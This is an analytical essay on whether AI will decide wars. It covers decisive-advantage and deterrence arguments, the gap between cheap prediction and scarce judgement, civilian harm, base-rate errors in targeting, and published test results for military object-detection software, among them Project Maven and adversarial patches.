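Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for a much larger advantage. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes a scenario in which billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any person, work on weapons day and night. They make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories mass-produce the weapons they design. A lead of one to three years could then be decisive, and a lead of months might suffice if progress were fast enough. The leader might not even need new factories, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's forces.

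His main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The example shows that quality can overwhelm numbers. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition aimed only to drive it out of Kuwait, leaving Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years.

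This argument conflicts with the case for precise mass. RAND's arithmetic works because a capable opponent can keep the gap in quality small. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to open a gap so wide that the rival is no longer a capable opponent. Under the square law, a force outnumbered ten to one needs weapons more than 100 times as lethal as its enemy's to win. The ratio of tanks lost in the Gulf War came close to that, but the Iraqi army was far behind in technology.

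Aschenbrenner also expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, this could become possible because AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, so the leader could afford systems that the rival had no time to counter. The leader would need to be nearly certain of destroying almost every weapon, since even a few that survived could destroy cities.

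Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from a similar fear but reach a different conclusion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state which expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI will try to prevent it by sabotaging the rival's AI projects with cyberattacks or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. In their view, this threat stops any state from building a decisive weapon alone. They call the stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

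Delaney divides their argument into three steps, using China and the United States as the example. For it to hold, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone, China must act on that fear, and the United States must back down. He gives the steps probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses about whether sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, not about whether superintelligence would win a war.

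Delaney also argues that the size of the gap matters more than who crosses some threshold first. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, or if China stole the American models, neither side would get a decisive lead. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Winter-Levy compares how fast progress in AI turns into military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. Aschenbrenner's argument requires the first to happen much faster than the second, for long enough to design, build and use weapons.

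RAND's finding on cyber defence applies to hacking, the quickest version of his argument. Attackers now have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. AI could reverse this by writing software with fewer flaws. If armies replaced their old code in time, a later superintelligence would find fewer ways in. But an AI that guards a network is also a target, and an intruder who took control of it could reach everything it protects.

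### The side that reorganises best

RAND concludes that the advantage may go to whichever side manages the transition best, even if its opponent has better algorithms. Andrew Marshall made a similar point about earlier revolutions in military affairs. ScienceBlog reports that RAND expects armies that simply add AI to their existing methods to lose to armies that rethink those methods. For the United States, this would mean accepting that it will lose many drones, keeping them simple and cheap, and treating deception as a main task.

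Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that whoever finds the best uses for AI will win. He points out that Russia had Europe's largest economy at the start of the industrial revolution, but Britain and Germany overtook it by industrialising faster. This claim is weaker than the claim that AI decides wars, because either side could use the technology well or waste it. It is also harder to test, because its supporters can always blame a defeat on the loser reorganising badly, unless they named the necessary changes beforehand.

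Brose did name several, and he expected resistance to them. Pilots don't want to lose their jobs to machines, defence companies earn billions from traditional weapons, and members of Congress protect the factories in their districts. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz also worries that American companies may lead the world in AI while their government is slow to adopt it, and that China might "get there later, but adopt the upside faster". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends recruiting technically skilled people as fighters as well as headquarters staff, rewarding those who report problems, and quickly dropping projects that fail. It wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and oversight rather than gut them for speed.

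## The case that uncertainty persists and civilian harm may grow

Two groups of critics make independent arguments against the optimists. Scholars of strategy argue that AI will leave war about as uncertain as before and may prolong it. Lawyers, ethicists and humanitarian bodies argue that civilians may suffer more even if weapons hit their intended targets precisely.

### Cheap prediction, scarce judgement

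In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies technology and war, split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from what is known, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Lindsay illustrates the difference in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it.

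Machine learning has made prediction easier, which increases demand for the data and judgement that people use with it. Some businesses have plenty of both. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay now works, gives his and Goldfarb's example of the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks follow predictable routes on good maps towards a goal that nobody disputes.

Good data is scarce in war because wars are rare and differ from one another, and the enemy conceals what it can. People on the same side also disagree about what they are fighting for. Even good data can lose its value quickly. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, explains why in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Once fighting starts, each side tries to act in ways the other doesn't expect,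 so a model trained on earlier behaviour may need retraining just when an army most wants to use it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay don't conclude that AI is useless to armies. They expect its value to vary with the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Clear goals** | Software can take over, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon fires at the wrong people |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and software work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

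The top right corner is the dangerous one, because the machine has clear orders and bad information.

### Whether to strike a truck

Suppose software monitoring a road at night estimates an 85% chance that a truck is carrying rockets. Whether to strike also depends on how bad it would be to destroy a civilian truck, compared with the benefit of destroying one carrying rockets. If k is that ratio and p is the probability that the truck is carrying rockets, the expected value of a strike is p − (1 − p)k, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). At 85%, a commander who thinks the mistake is four times as bad as the success is good would strike, because the threshold is 80%, but one who thinks it is nine times as bad would hold fire, because the threshold is 90%.

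The two commanders are judging the same truck with the same forecast, and no amount of extra footage would show which of them has the right k. A real decision would involve more factors. For example, the commander might be able to wait, or the driver's children might be in the cab. The law also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't give a percentage at which doubt ends.

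Better prediction leaves less room for disagreement. If a target has a 99% chance of being correctly identified, a commander would hold fire only if they thought a mistaken strike was more than 99 times as bad as letting a real target go. The argument is therefore strongest where predictions stay mediocre, which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect to be common in war, and on questions that prediction can't answer, such as whether the deaths of the driver's children would be excessive.

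Commanders can sometimes set k in advance. A warship's defences can fire automatically at incoming missiles because, as the ICRC notes, such systems generally work in controlled environments against clearly defined military objects. For a truck on the road, the right k may change overnight because a market has opened or ceasefire talks have begun. When k can be set in advance, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect decisions to concentrate at the top of an army, where someone writes the rule. In cases like the truck, decisions move down to whoever is watching the target.

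### Larger organisations and new targets

If prediction creates more decisions, armies will need more people who can make them. Someone has to choose the data, check it, repair the software and work out what its output means. Goldfarb and Lindsay imagine a corporal who must understand local politics and be able to reprogram a system in the field. They point out that earlier automation moved human work around without removing most of it. Guided weapons, for example, let armies use fewer bombs but required more elaborate command and intelligence. They also argue that as more people share in each decision, it gets harder to say who is responsible for it.

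The evidence on size is mixed. The study republished by The Republic of Agora, in which small staffs with AI agents outperformed larger ones, counts against the prediction. Lindsay's March 2026 article in The Conversation, *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, supports it. He wrote that American forces could strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours only because of decades of practice and the countless people who keep the systems running. Both could be true if AI shrinks the planning staff but adds engineers and analysts elsewhere, so a fair test would count everyone who supports the software.

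Data and judgement also become worth attacking. An enemy can corrupt the data or go "beyond the training set", as Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) put it in *Prediction and Judgment*, by fighting in a way the software has never met. It can attack judgement by spreading disinformation, trying to split an alliance, or presenting lawful targets that would cause a scandal if struck. The enemy doesn't need better AI than the other side to do any of this. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy" instead of quick robotic wars. Their forecast assumes that the enemy survives the opening attacks and has time to adapt. That assumption fails in Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a superintelligent side disarms its rival at once.

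### Too much information

Some critics think AI will create new uncertainty. Csernatoni argues that the fog of war used to come from a lack of knowledge, whereas AI creates it by producing scores, lists and recommendations faster than anyone can evaluate them. Clausewitz noticed that a stream of reports can make a commander hesitate, but Csernatoni fears a "manufactured clarity" that makes commanders overconfident.

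A score of 85% looks the same on a screen whether it is based on a week of surveillance or one old phone record. When software identifies a vehicle, operators can at least compare its answer with the actual vehicle afterwards and retrain the model if it was wrong. But *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, points out that when language models are used for intelligence analysis and planning, there may be no single object to check a plan against.

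Errors can also build up when one system feeds another, as the ICRC warns in its submission. If five systems work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, all five will be right only about 77% of the time, assuming their errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way.

The number of targets is another concern. Giving each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran an hour of one analyst's time would take 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A large military could manage that, and staff had probably prepared many of those targets long before. It gets harder later in a war. A former senior official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, an army is getting through its prepared list, commanders start demanding new targets, and the question becomes "how fast can you generate targets?"

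A related problem with older software was that nobody could test it properly. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Its software would rely on assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle. Parnas knew that militaries often made software reliable by fixing it in the field. They flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam there were debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. Lindsay uses the case against today's more ambitious promises about AI, but it applies much less to systems such as Maven, which has run for years and given its developers many chances to fix it.

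Machines may also misinterpret human signals. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) describes a RAND wargame with both human players and automated forces. The machines tended to treat a withdrawal meant to calm a crisis as an advantage to exploit, and to treat an advance meant to show determination as an imminent threat and attack. Players then had to guess how the other side's machines, as well as its people, would respond to a move. The game predates today's language models, so it doesn't show how often current systems would make the same mistake.

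### What language models change

The optimists' best reply is that AI is now used for work that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserved for people. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Jon Bateman contrasts Project Maven's original computer vision with language models, which people can use to research and reason about almost anything.

The change weakens one part of Lindsay's 2023 argument. He took eight conditions that favour machine learning, listed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and found that war fails nearly all of them. For example, war rarely gives clear feedback, and it changes quickly, a problem that AI will worsen if it speeds war up. War most easily meets the condition of tolerance for error, since armies accept that some bombs will miss. But another condition is that a task should not need long chains of reasoning based on background knowledge or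 common sense, and language models can now do a good deal of such reasoning.

A commander could give a model the campaign's aims, the rules of engagement and the latest reports, and ask for the arguments for and against striking the truck. The model could apply those aims to a situation that nobody had foreseen or written a rule for. Lindsay classes generative AI as prediction because it works by statistical inference. This is correct about the mechanism, but a good analysis of a strike is useful however the software produced it. The line between judgement that people can specify in advance and judgement they can't is much less firm than it was in 2020.

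The data problem remains. A model given many reports may detect that two of them conflict, but not an error that they all share. Disputes over goals also remain. When allies disagree about bombing a power station, a model can set out the case for each side, but the governments still have to decide whose view prevails. If models do become good at applying a commander's wishes, people would still matter, but perhaps far fewer of them. Goldfarb and Lindsay's own reasoning implies that corporals would then make fewer decisions and whoever writes the instructions would have more power.

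### A reputation for precision

Legal and ethical critics would worry even if the software worked well. Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that military claims of accuracy confuse precision, which is hitting the designated target, with discrimination, which is choosing a legitimate one. If the public takes "accurate" to mean both, a better guidance system can win approval for strikes on badly chosen people.

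Suchman also questions the categories used to train military AI. Developers trained the first version of Maven on 150,000 images hand-labelled with 38 categories, and she asks what exactly makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". When enemies don't wear uniforms, analysts infer hostility from how people move and whom they meet. Cameras and software record movement well, so analysts can easily treat unusual movement as evidence of intent.

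She supports this with the American drone campaign in Pakistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 3,341 deaths from 2004 to 2015. It identified 52 of the dead as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children, and could only class the remaining 2,565, or 77%, as "other". These figures cast doubt on official assurances that drones could reliably tell terrorists from innocent people, but they don't show that most of the unidentified dead were civilians. Because the campaign came before Maven, they are evidence about the practice to which AI was later added, not about AI's effect on it.

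Better images may not help if the people watching them already expect an enemy. In 2010 American forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan province after a drone crew watched them on live video. Suchman cites the scholar Lauren Wilcox, who doubts that sharper vision corrects such mistakes when observers already feel that the people on the screen are dangerous. Arkin would instead replace the frightened observer with a machine. That would work only if the people who labelled the machine's training images did not share the observer's suspicions.

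In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that AI enlarges the class of things armies may attack, a process they call "warification". Software can flag a vehicle that moves oddly or a building that houses both civilians and suspected militants, giving analysts potential targets they might never have considered. The result, they write, is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets". Because the system seems objective, staff are less likely to challenge what it flags.

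Dorsey and Moffett add that states increasingly weigh proportionality before taking the precautions the law requires first. Verifying the target, one of those precautions, might show that the militants left last week or that the building is empty at night. A staff that goes straight to proportionality takes the target as given and asks only how many deaths it can accept. Because precautions take time, they are the obvious step to cut when an army wants more strikes.

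The Lieber Institute essay cites about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran as a challenge to the promise of precision. That total alone can't show whether AI raised or lowered the toll, which depends on the number of strikes and how the same forces would have fought without AI. But it does show why accuracy per strike is the wrong measure of success in protecting civilians. An army that halves civilian deaths per strike but carries out three times as many strikes kills 50 percent more civilians.

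### Killing as a routine

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that many of history's worst killings were systematic and orderly, in reply to Arkin's hope that calm machines would fight more humanely than angry soldiers. According to a summary from Utrecht University, their comparisons include the way the Nazis classified human beings. They expect autonomous weapons to make operators feel less responsible as killing becomes a computerised procedure, and to reduce the people targeted to objects to sort.

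*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses the terms "routinisation" and "dehumanisation", from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Routinisation means dividing a terrible act into small technical tasks so that nobody has to face the whole of it. One person cleans the data, another sets a threshold and a third approves a list. In Tank's interview *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz extends the worry to decision-support systems, where a person still gives the order. She argues that such systems place people inside a chain of actions that favours speed and scale and wears down moral restraint.

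The history shows that a lack of emotion doesn't guarantee decent conduct, but it doesn't show that machines would behave worse than soldiers, who have also massacred people out of rage and fear. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made this point in 2023, arguing that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human who sees clearly and reasons calmly. Schwarz and Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), part of a symposium on his article. Evidence about casualties couldn't settle the whole dispute, because the ICRC and others also object on principle to reducing a person to data points that trigger a weapon.

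The ICRC also makes a more practical argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people, comparing them with anti-personnel landmines. Armies could in theory use landmines lawfully, but overwhelmingly have not. Arkin proposes confining robots to specialised missions, but the armies that buy them may likewise not accept his limits.

### Policy or technology

Optimists can answer that most of this criticism is about policy. Commanders decide how many civilian deaths to accept and how long to spend checking a target, and they could make bad choices without AI. Lindsay, a sceptic about military AI, partly agrees. He thinks Israel's lax rules of engagement probably explain more of the civilian deaths in Gaza than excessive trust in its Lavender software does. The officials whom Klare cites on the Minab strike likewise blamed people more than technology. If loose rules are the cause, withdrawing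 the software would not tighten them and might remove tools that warn of civilians nearby.

The ICRC accepts much of this. It says the effect on civilians will depend on how armies design and use the systems, and that careful use could help them find civilians and choose less harmful weapons. But it warns that software cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy and will repeat the policy's harm faster and on a larger scale.

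That warning is the best answer to the optimists because it explains how technology can matter even when policy is at fault. A staff that can find only one target a day will do limited damage under a loose rule. If software lets the same staff find 100 a day, the same rule permits up to 100 times as many strikes. A strict rule would also cover more strikes, and whatever protection it gives would grow too. Critics need a separate argument to show that AI loosens the rules, and they claim that a reputation for precision makes force easier to justify. Historians could test this by checking whether governments relaxed their limits on civilian harm after acquiring more accurate weapons, and whether they cited accuracy as the reason.

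## Whether machines can tell fighters from civilians

Faster targeting is less dangerous to civilians if the software identifies targets correctly. Officials and companies often give a single accuracy figure for this, but the figure may refer to any of three tasks: recognising an object such as a tank, recognising that a person is armed, or judging that a person is a lawful target. Each task is harder than the one before, and a high score for recognising tanks is weak evidence that the software can tell whether a person is armed or a lawful target.

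### From a tank to a lawful target

Tanks are the easy case because they have a distinctive shape, civilians don't drive them, and engineers can check the software's answer against the real vehicle. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez (2026) trained a model that handles text and images to identify details of military vehicles in a standard set of radar images, and it was 98% accurate. A human analyst may need months of training and years of practice to do this well.

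Weapons are harder to detect because they are small, often half hidden, and similar in shape to harmless objects. The basic detector in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), trained on only 400 images, mistook an infrared thermometer and a mobile phone for firearms. Better training helps a lot. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) found 90.2% of the weapons in 2,191 images it had never processed, and 94.3% of its detections were correct. These results may not carry over to high-flying drones, because a rifle fills far fewer pixels in their footage than in a security camera's.

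Knowing that someone is armed doesn't settle whether an army may lawfully attack them. A shepherd, a police officer or a shopkeeper guarding his stock may carry a rifle and still be a civilian. An army may attack an unarmed soldier asleep in a barracks, but not an army medic with a pistol or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose their protection while they participate directly in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines direct participation as a particular person's involvement in hostile acts, as distinct from the general conduct of the war. A farmer who plants a bomb at night may be protected again the next morning, when he is ploughing and looks like any other farmer.

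An image is sometimes enough to show that people are taking part in hostilities, as when a crew is firing a mortar. On a front line that most civilians have left, many other fighters can be identified by their uniforms and vehicles. In a city where fighters wear ordinary clothes, an army has to infer a person's role from intercepted calls, informants and phone records. Facial recognition is of limited help because even a correct match gives only a name, not what the person does in the war. Clearview AI, which has offered its system to Ukraine, claims to have two billion face images from Russian social media, but Wood and colleagues consider its reliability unclear.

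The third task is also very hard to test. Investigators often never learn whether a dead man was a fighter, as with most of those killed in the drone campaign in Pakistan. Without reliable answers to check against, nobody can score the software properly. Most published figures are therefore about recognizing objects, and a few are about recognizing weapons.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose an army searches a population of 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. Its software finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. The resulting list contains 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so only about 65% of the people on it are fighters. A 1% error rate puts this many civilians on the list because civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1.

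The share of fighters among adults, here 2%, is the base rate. If b is the base rate, s the share of fighters that the software finds and f the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are fighters is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). The result depends heavily on f:

| Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share who are fighters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
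| 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |

An "error rate" can mean the share of civilians the software flags or the share of flagged people who are civilians. In the middle row, the first is 1% and the second is 35%. The rate reported for Israel's Lavender is a share of flagged people, so it can't be used as f in the formula.

People are bad at this kind of reasoning. In an example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but because only 1% of those screened have cancer, only about 7% of the women who test positive have it. An officer who hears that software correctly clears 99% of civilians could easily assume that 99% of the people it flags are fighters.

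The base rate also changes while the software stays the same. If the software with a 1% false-positive rate were used in a compound where half the adults are fighters, about 99% of the people it flagged would be fighters. If most of the fighters left the original area and only 2,000 remained among the million adults, the share there would be about 15%. So an accuracy figure from the first month of a war may be badly wrong by the sixth.

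This helps explain why planners accept more mistakes at sea. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes their reasoning in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). In a war in the western Pacific, officers might treat everything in a section of sea as hostile once civilian ships had been warned and given time to leave. Almost every vessel still there would belong to the enemy, but a fishing crew that missed the warning would be in great danger.

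When targets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can flag far more innocent people than targets. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program, searched phone records for terrorist couriers in Pakistan. According to slides The Intercept published as *SKYNET*, its false-alarm rate could be as low as 0.18% if the agency accepted missing half of the couriers. The records covered about 55 million people, so that rate could mean mislabelling about 99,000 of them, as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out. The NSA also claimed a rate of 0.008% in some cases, which would still mean mislabelling 4,400 people. If there were 1,000 couriers and the program found 500, couriers would make up about 10% of the people flagged at the lower rate and 0.5% at the higher one. The developers had only seven known couriers to test the program on, so even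 the share it missed is very uncertain.

A list like this can still be useful for choosing whom to investigate, provided that nobody treats the people on it as targets. Reducing 55 million people to 5,000 saves a great deal of work.

### What a second source adds

The usual remedy is to require more evidence. Suppose a second source, such as a network of informants, also identifies 90% of the fighters and wrongly accuses 1% of the civilians, and its mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If the army requires both sources to agree, 16,200 fighters and 98 civilians remain on the list, so more than 99% of the people on it are fighters, but the army now misses 3,800 fighters instead of 2,000.

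Real sources often make the same mistakes, though. SKYNET apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report. A journalist's calls, journeys and meetings may all look suspicious, though the job explains them all. In the example above, suppose that half of the 9,800 civilians were on the list for a reason that also misled the second source. About 4,950 civilians would then pass both checks, and fighters would make up 77% of those left. If the second source repeated all of the software's mistakes, it would remove no civilians.

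More data can even lead to more mistakes. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that monitors 1,000 traits, such as visits to particular places, and flags anyone who matches a suspicious profile on at least 15 of them. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each trait, so on average matches five. In a city of one million innocent people, the system would flag about 226. That would hardly matter in a search for 20,000 fighters, but in a search for ten, almost everyone flagged would be innocent. By the same formula, doubling the traits to 2,000 and keeping the threshold at 15 would raise the 226 to more than 80,000. An agency can raise the threshold as it collects more data, but then it will miss more of the people it is looking for.

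Pollanen's basic calculation treats the traits as independent, but someone who lives next door to a militant could match dozens of them for that reason alone.

Both problems affect the weapon detector described earlier. About four in five of its test images contained a weapon, but on an ordinary street the figure might be one in 1,000. At that rate, the detector would raise nearly 50 false alarms for every weapon it found, assuming one weapon in each image that contained any and as many false detections per image as in the test. The developers reduce false alarms by requiring a detection to appear in several video frames. That removes momentary errors, but a phone that looks like a pistol in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

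### Test results from 2017 to 2026

Accounts of Project Maven's early accuracy differ. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. Even after a contractor helped them make some use of it, more than half of its detections were wrong. Both accounts may be true, because software can label most vehicles correctly and also label many rocks as vehicles.

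In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental program for recognising missiles. It had been trained on one sensor's images of a single missile seen at an angle, but the test used another sensor's images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, quoted in the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time while its confidence was 90%. A commander who required 80% confidence before striking would have accepted its answers and been wrong about three times in four.

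The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps. Katie Livingstone wrote in Air Force Times in March 2026 that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither article gives a bad-weather figure for the analysts, who presumably did worse in those conditions too.

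These figures are now out of date. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, says the program has improved its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The claim is plausible for common objects in clear images, but outsiders can't check it because NGA's web page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, gives no scores or test conditions.

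Public tests from 2026 had mixed results. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 military images that none of them had trained on. The best detector scored 29.3% on average precision, a measure out of 100% that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. No detector reached 10% on a stricter version of the score for small objects filmed from the air.

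Those results understate what armies can do. The developers had trained the detectors on civilian images, and some of the detectors are several years old. The scoring was also harsh in places, since a detector could find a tank but lose points because the box it drew left out the gun barrel. But the test was too easy in another way, because it put tanks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class, so a detector could get full marks without telling a tank from a school bus.

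Large general-purpose models do better, at least on civilian scenes. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on more than 35,000 questions about drone photographs of vehicles. The tasks included counting cars, estimating their size and finding the same car in a second photograph. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 59.88 out of 100. The best model built for robots scored 43.29, and three models built for overhead images scored lower than all 18 robot models.

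GPT-6 Astra ran on a low-effort setting, and more reasoning raised its score from 57 to 77 on one task, working out where the drone was from the car's point of view. On a group of eight tasks, its score fell by about 16 points between the lowest and highest flights, and by about 12 as the camera tilted from 30 degrees to straight down. No AI model reached 27 at naming a car's make and model, even with several views of it. Telling two family cars apart is harder than telling a car from a tank, but an analyst has to do it when following one white saloon through a city full of them.

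### Training on the wrong battlefield

A detector learns whatever separates the labelled examples in its training images, which may include the background. If most of the examples show vehicles on sand, it may partly learn to recognise dark shapes on pale ground. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's algorithms had become good enough in the desert, but that their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green.

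In Ukraine in 2022, image-recognition software failed to recognise tanks or handle snow. It also couldn't distinguish a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so it was no use for assessing damage. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the companies retrain the software. Detection scores, which had been 10% to 30%, then began to recover.

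Retraining works, but it takes time and examples, and an army is short of both when a war begins. Photographs of a Russian missile launcher from every side are much harder to get than the pictures of pedestrians that carmakers need. Developers partly fill the gap with artificial images. Labelling the images is also a problem. Maven's first labellers were military volunteers, some of whom got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. NGA has since offered $700 million for labelling work.

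Retraining for one setting can also hurt performance in another. When Liezenga and colleagues trained one detector further on civilian drone footage, its score on military images taken from the air rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, but its score on images taken from the ground fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) think that analysts who understand the limits of the training data can anticipate many such errors. This is sensible advice for objects, because analysts can easily act on a warning that the software has never processed snow.

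It is much harder to allow for changes in how people behave. Frequent changes of address, one of Lavender's signs of militancy, may be unusual in peacetime, but once bombing has forced whole neighbourhoods to move several times, many civilians will show the same sign. The war has then made the training data out of date, and the new errors are correlated, because everyone who fled moved for the same reason.

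### Camouflage and altered images

The enemy can also make the images harder to read. Ihor Matviyuk runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. He told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged, though it works well against large attacks in the open. As a manufacturer, he has little reason to understate what the product can do. Decoys exploit the opposite error, in which the software detects a target that isn't real.

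Vegetation can cause both kinds of error even when the enemy does nothing to cause them. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on images taken under trees. In scenes with nobody in them, the detector GLIP marked about 21 people per image at one common sensitivity setting. Another detector, further trained for the task, marked only a few. Rescuers can walk over and check a false alarm, which may be impossible for a drone crew.

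A more technical trick is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to fool a particular kind of detection software. The attacker adds a pattern to pictures of a vehicle, runs them through a copy of the detector and checks its confidence score for a vehicle being there. A computer then adjusts the pattern repeatedly to lower that score. To a person, the result looks like a colourful poster on a car roof.

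Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed such patterns and photographed them outdoors from above. In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best. Outdoors, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better, cutting the detector's confidence to between a fifth and a third of its normal level. But they attacked YOLOv3, an old detector, and knew exactly how it worked, which an enemy rarely would.

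Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, got weaker results under stricter conditions. They measured which colours their printer could produce, limited the pattern to a size that would fit on a vehicle's flat surface, and tested it on models other than the ones they had designed it against. Their outdoor test detected no effect, though it was too small to rule out the 12% success rate they had found in simulation. Much of the apparent effect on object detectors came from having any object of that size on the roof. An army may therefore be able to hide a truck nearly as well with a plain tarpaulin, which doesn't require a copy of the enemy's software.

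Patches like these make software miss vehicles, which mainly endangers the troops who rely on that software. Civilians would be in more danger if a pattern made an ordinary car look like a military one, or if fighters copied ambulance markings until attackers stopped trusting them.

### Where machines beat people

Machines can review far more images than people can. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Comparing 60% with 84% is misleading for images that no analyst would have opened, because software that finds 60% of the launchers in them adds a great deal, as long as someone checks what it finds.

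Software also doesn't get bored. Kraus recounts that during an American raid in Maven's early days, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Most of Maven's detections were still wrong at the time. An unreliable detector can be a useful second check for a crew watching one place closely, because the crew can dismiss a false alarm at a glance.

Progress has been slower when no person checks the machine's identifications. In March 2026 Manson said that automatic target recognition on American autonomous drones had not been successful. Software on a small drone has to rely on the drone's own cameras and computer, and on a drone boat, seawater on a single lens can interrupt tracking.

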